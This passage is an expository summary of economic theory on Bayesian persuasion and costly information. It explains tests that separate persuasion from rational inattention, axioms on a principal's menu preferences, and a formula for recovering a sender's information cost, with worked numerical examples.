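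Someone who bears the cost of her own information would not do this. Learning the state is worth 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19 in the first menu and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.33 in the second. Exchanging the signals would raise her total payoff from 0.19 to 0.33, so there is an improving attention cycle whatever her attention cost. But a sender could have caused this pattern if he benefits from her knowing the state with the first menu and not knowing it with the second. The paper also gives a reverse example, where a separable attention cost explains the choices but no sender with free information does.

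A stricter version of the test applies when the sender cares only about the receiver's action, as the prosecutor does. Suppose there are three equally likely states and the receiver always chooses the action that suits the state. These choices are consistent with persuasion, because a sender who shares her aims would reveal everything. But suppose her first action is a safe choice and each of the others requires only 60 percent confidence in its own state. Then a signal could leave her at the prior a third of the time and otherwise make her two-thirds sure of the second or third state. She would still take each action a third of the time, so a sender who cares only about actions would get the same payoff as under full revelation. He could do better by giving her more information when the signal leaves her at the prior, so full revelation could not have been optimal for him.

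### Inferring the sender's cost from the menus he prefers

*Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* instead uses data on the sender, a principal who chooses which menu of options to give a biased agent before any information arrives. He may prefer a small menu, to prevent her from making choices he dislikes, or a larger one, so that she can respond to what she learns. The paper's axioms on his ranking of menus identify when he behaves as if he will persuade her. It has separate results for free information, for costly information, and for an agent whose bias he does not know.

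One axiom requires that if he would prefer menu A to menu B at every posterior the agent might hold, then he prefers A before knowing the posterior. Another reflects his need to choose information in advance. If he values menu A as much as a fixed option f, and menu B as much as a fixed option g, then he must like an even mixture of f and g at least as much as a menu formed by mixing A and B. This is because he can choose a different signal for each separate menu, but must use a single signal for both parts of the mixed menu.

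In the costly version, the principal's value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over τ of {E_τ[b_A(μ)] − c(τ)},

where b_A(μ) is his expected payoff from the agent's choice at the posterior μ. His ranking of menus can then reveal c. For a given signal, compare his value of a menu when he gets the signal free with his value when he has to pay for whatever information he chooses. The difference cannot exceed the cost of the signal, because he could always pay for it. It equals the cost if the signal is the one he would choose for that menu. The largest difference over all menus therefore recovers the cost:

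c(τ) = sup over A of {E_τ[b_A(μ)] − U(A)}.

In the trial with k = 2, the prosecutor's best investigation is worth 0.497 to him before subtracting its cost of 0.200, and 0.297 after. For the investigation with posteriors 0 and 0.5, the difference is 0.600 − 0.297 = 0.303, which is less than its cost of 0.390. To recover the remaining 0.087, the analyst would need menus with higher stakes, for which such a thorough investigation is closer to optimal.

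The paper extends the method to a principal who, after seeing the posterior, can also pay to reduce the agent's bias. It compares signals by the value of the whole menu at each posterior, including the best use of bias reduction, so the cost of reducing bias does not distort the estimated cost of information.

The cost c need not be separable, but an analyst who has recovered it can test separability directly by tossing a fair coin to choose between two signals and checking whether the cost of this mixture equals the average of the two signals' costs. Collecting the data is difficult because recovering even one signal's cost exactly may require the principal to rank a very large number of menus.
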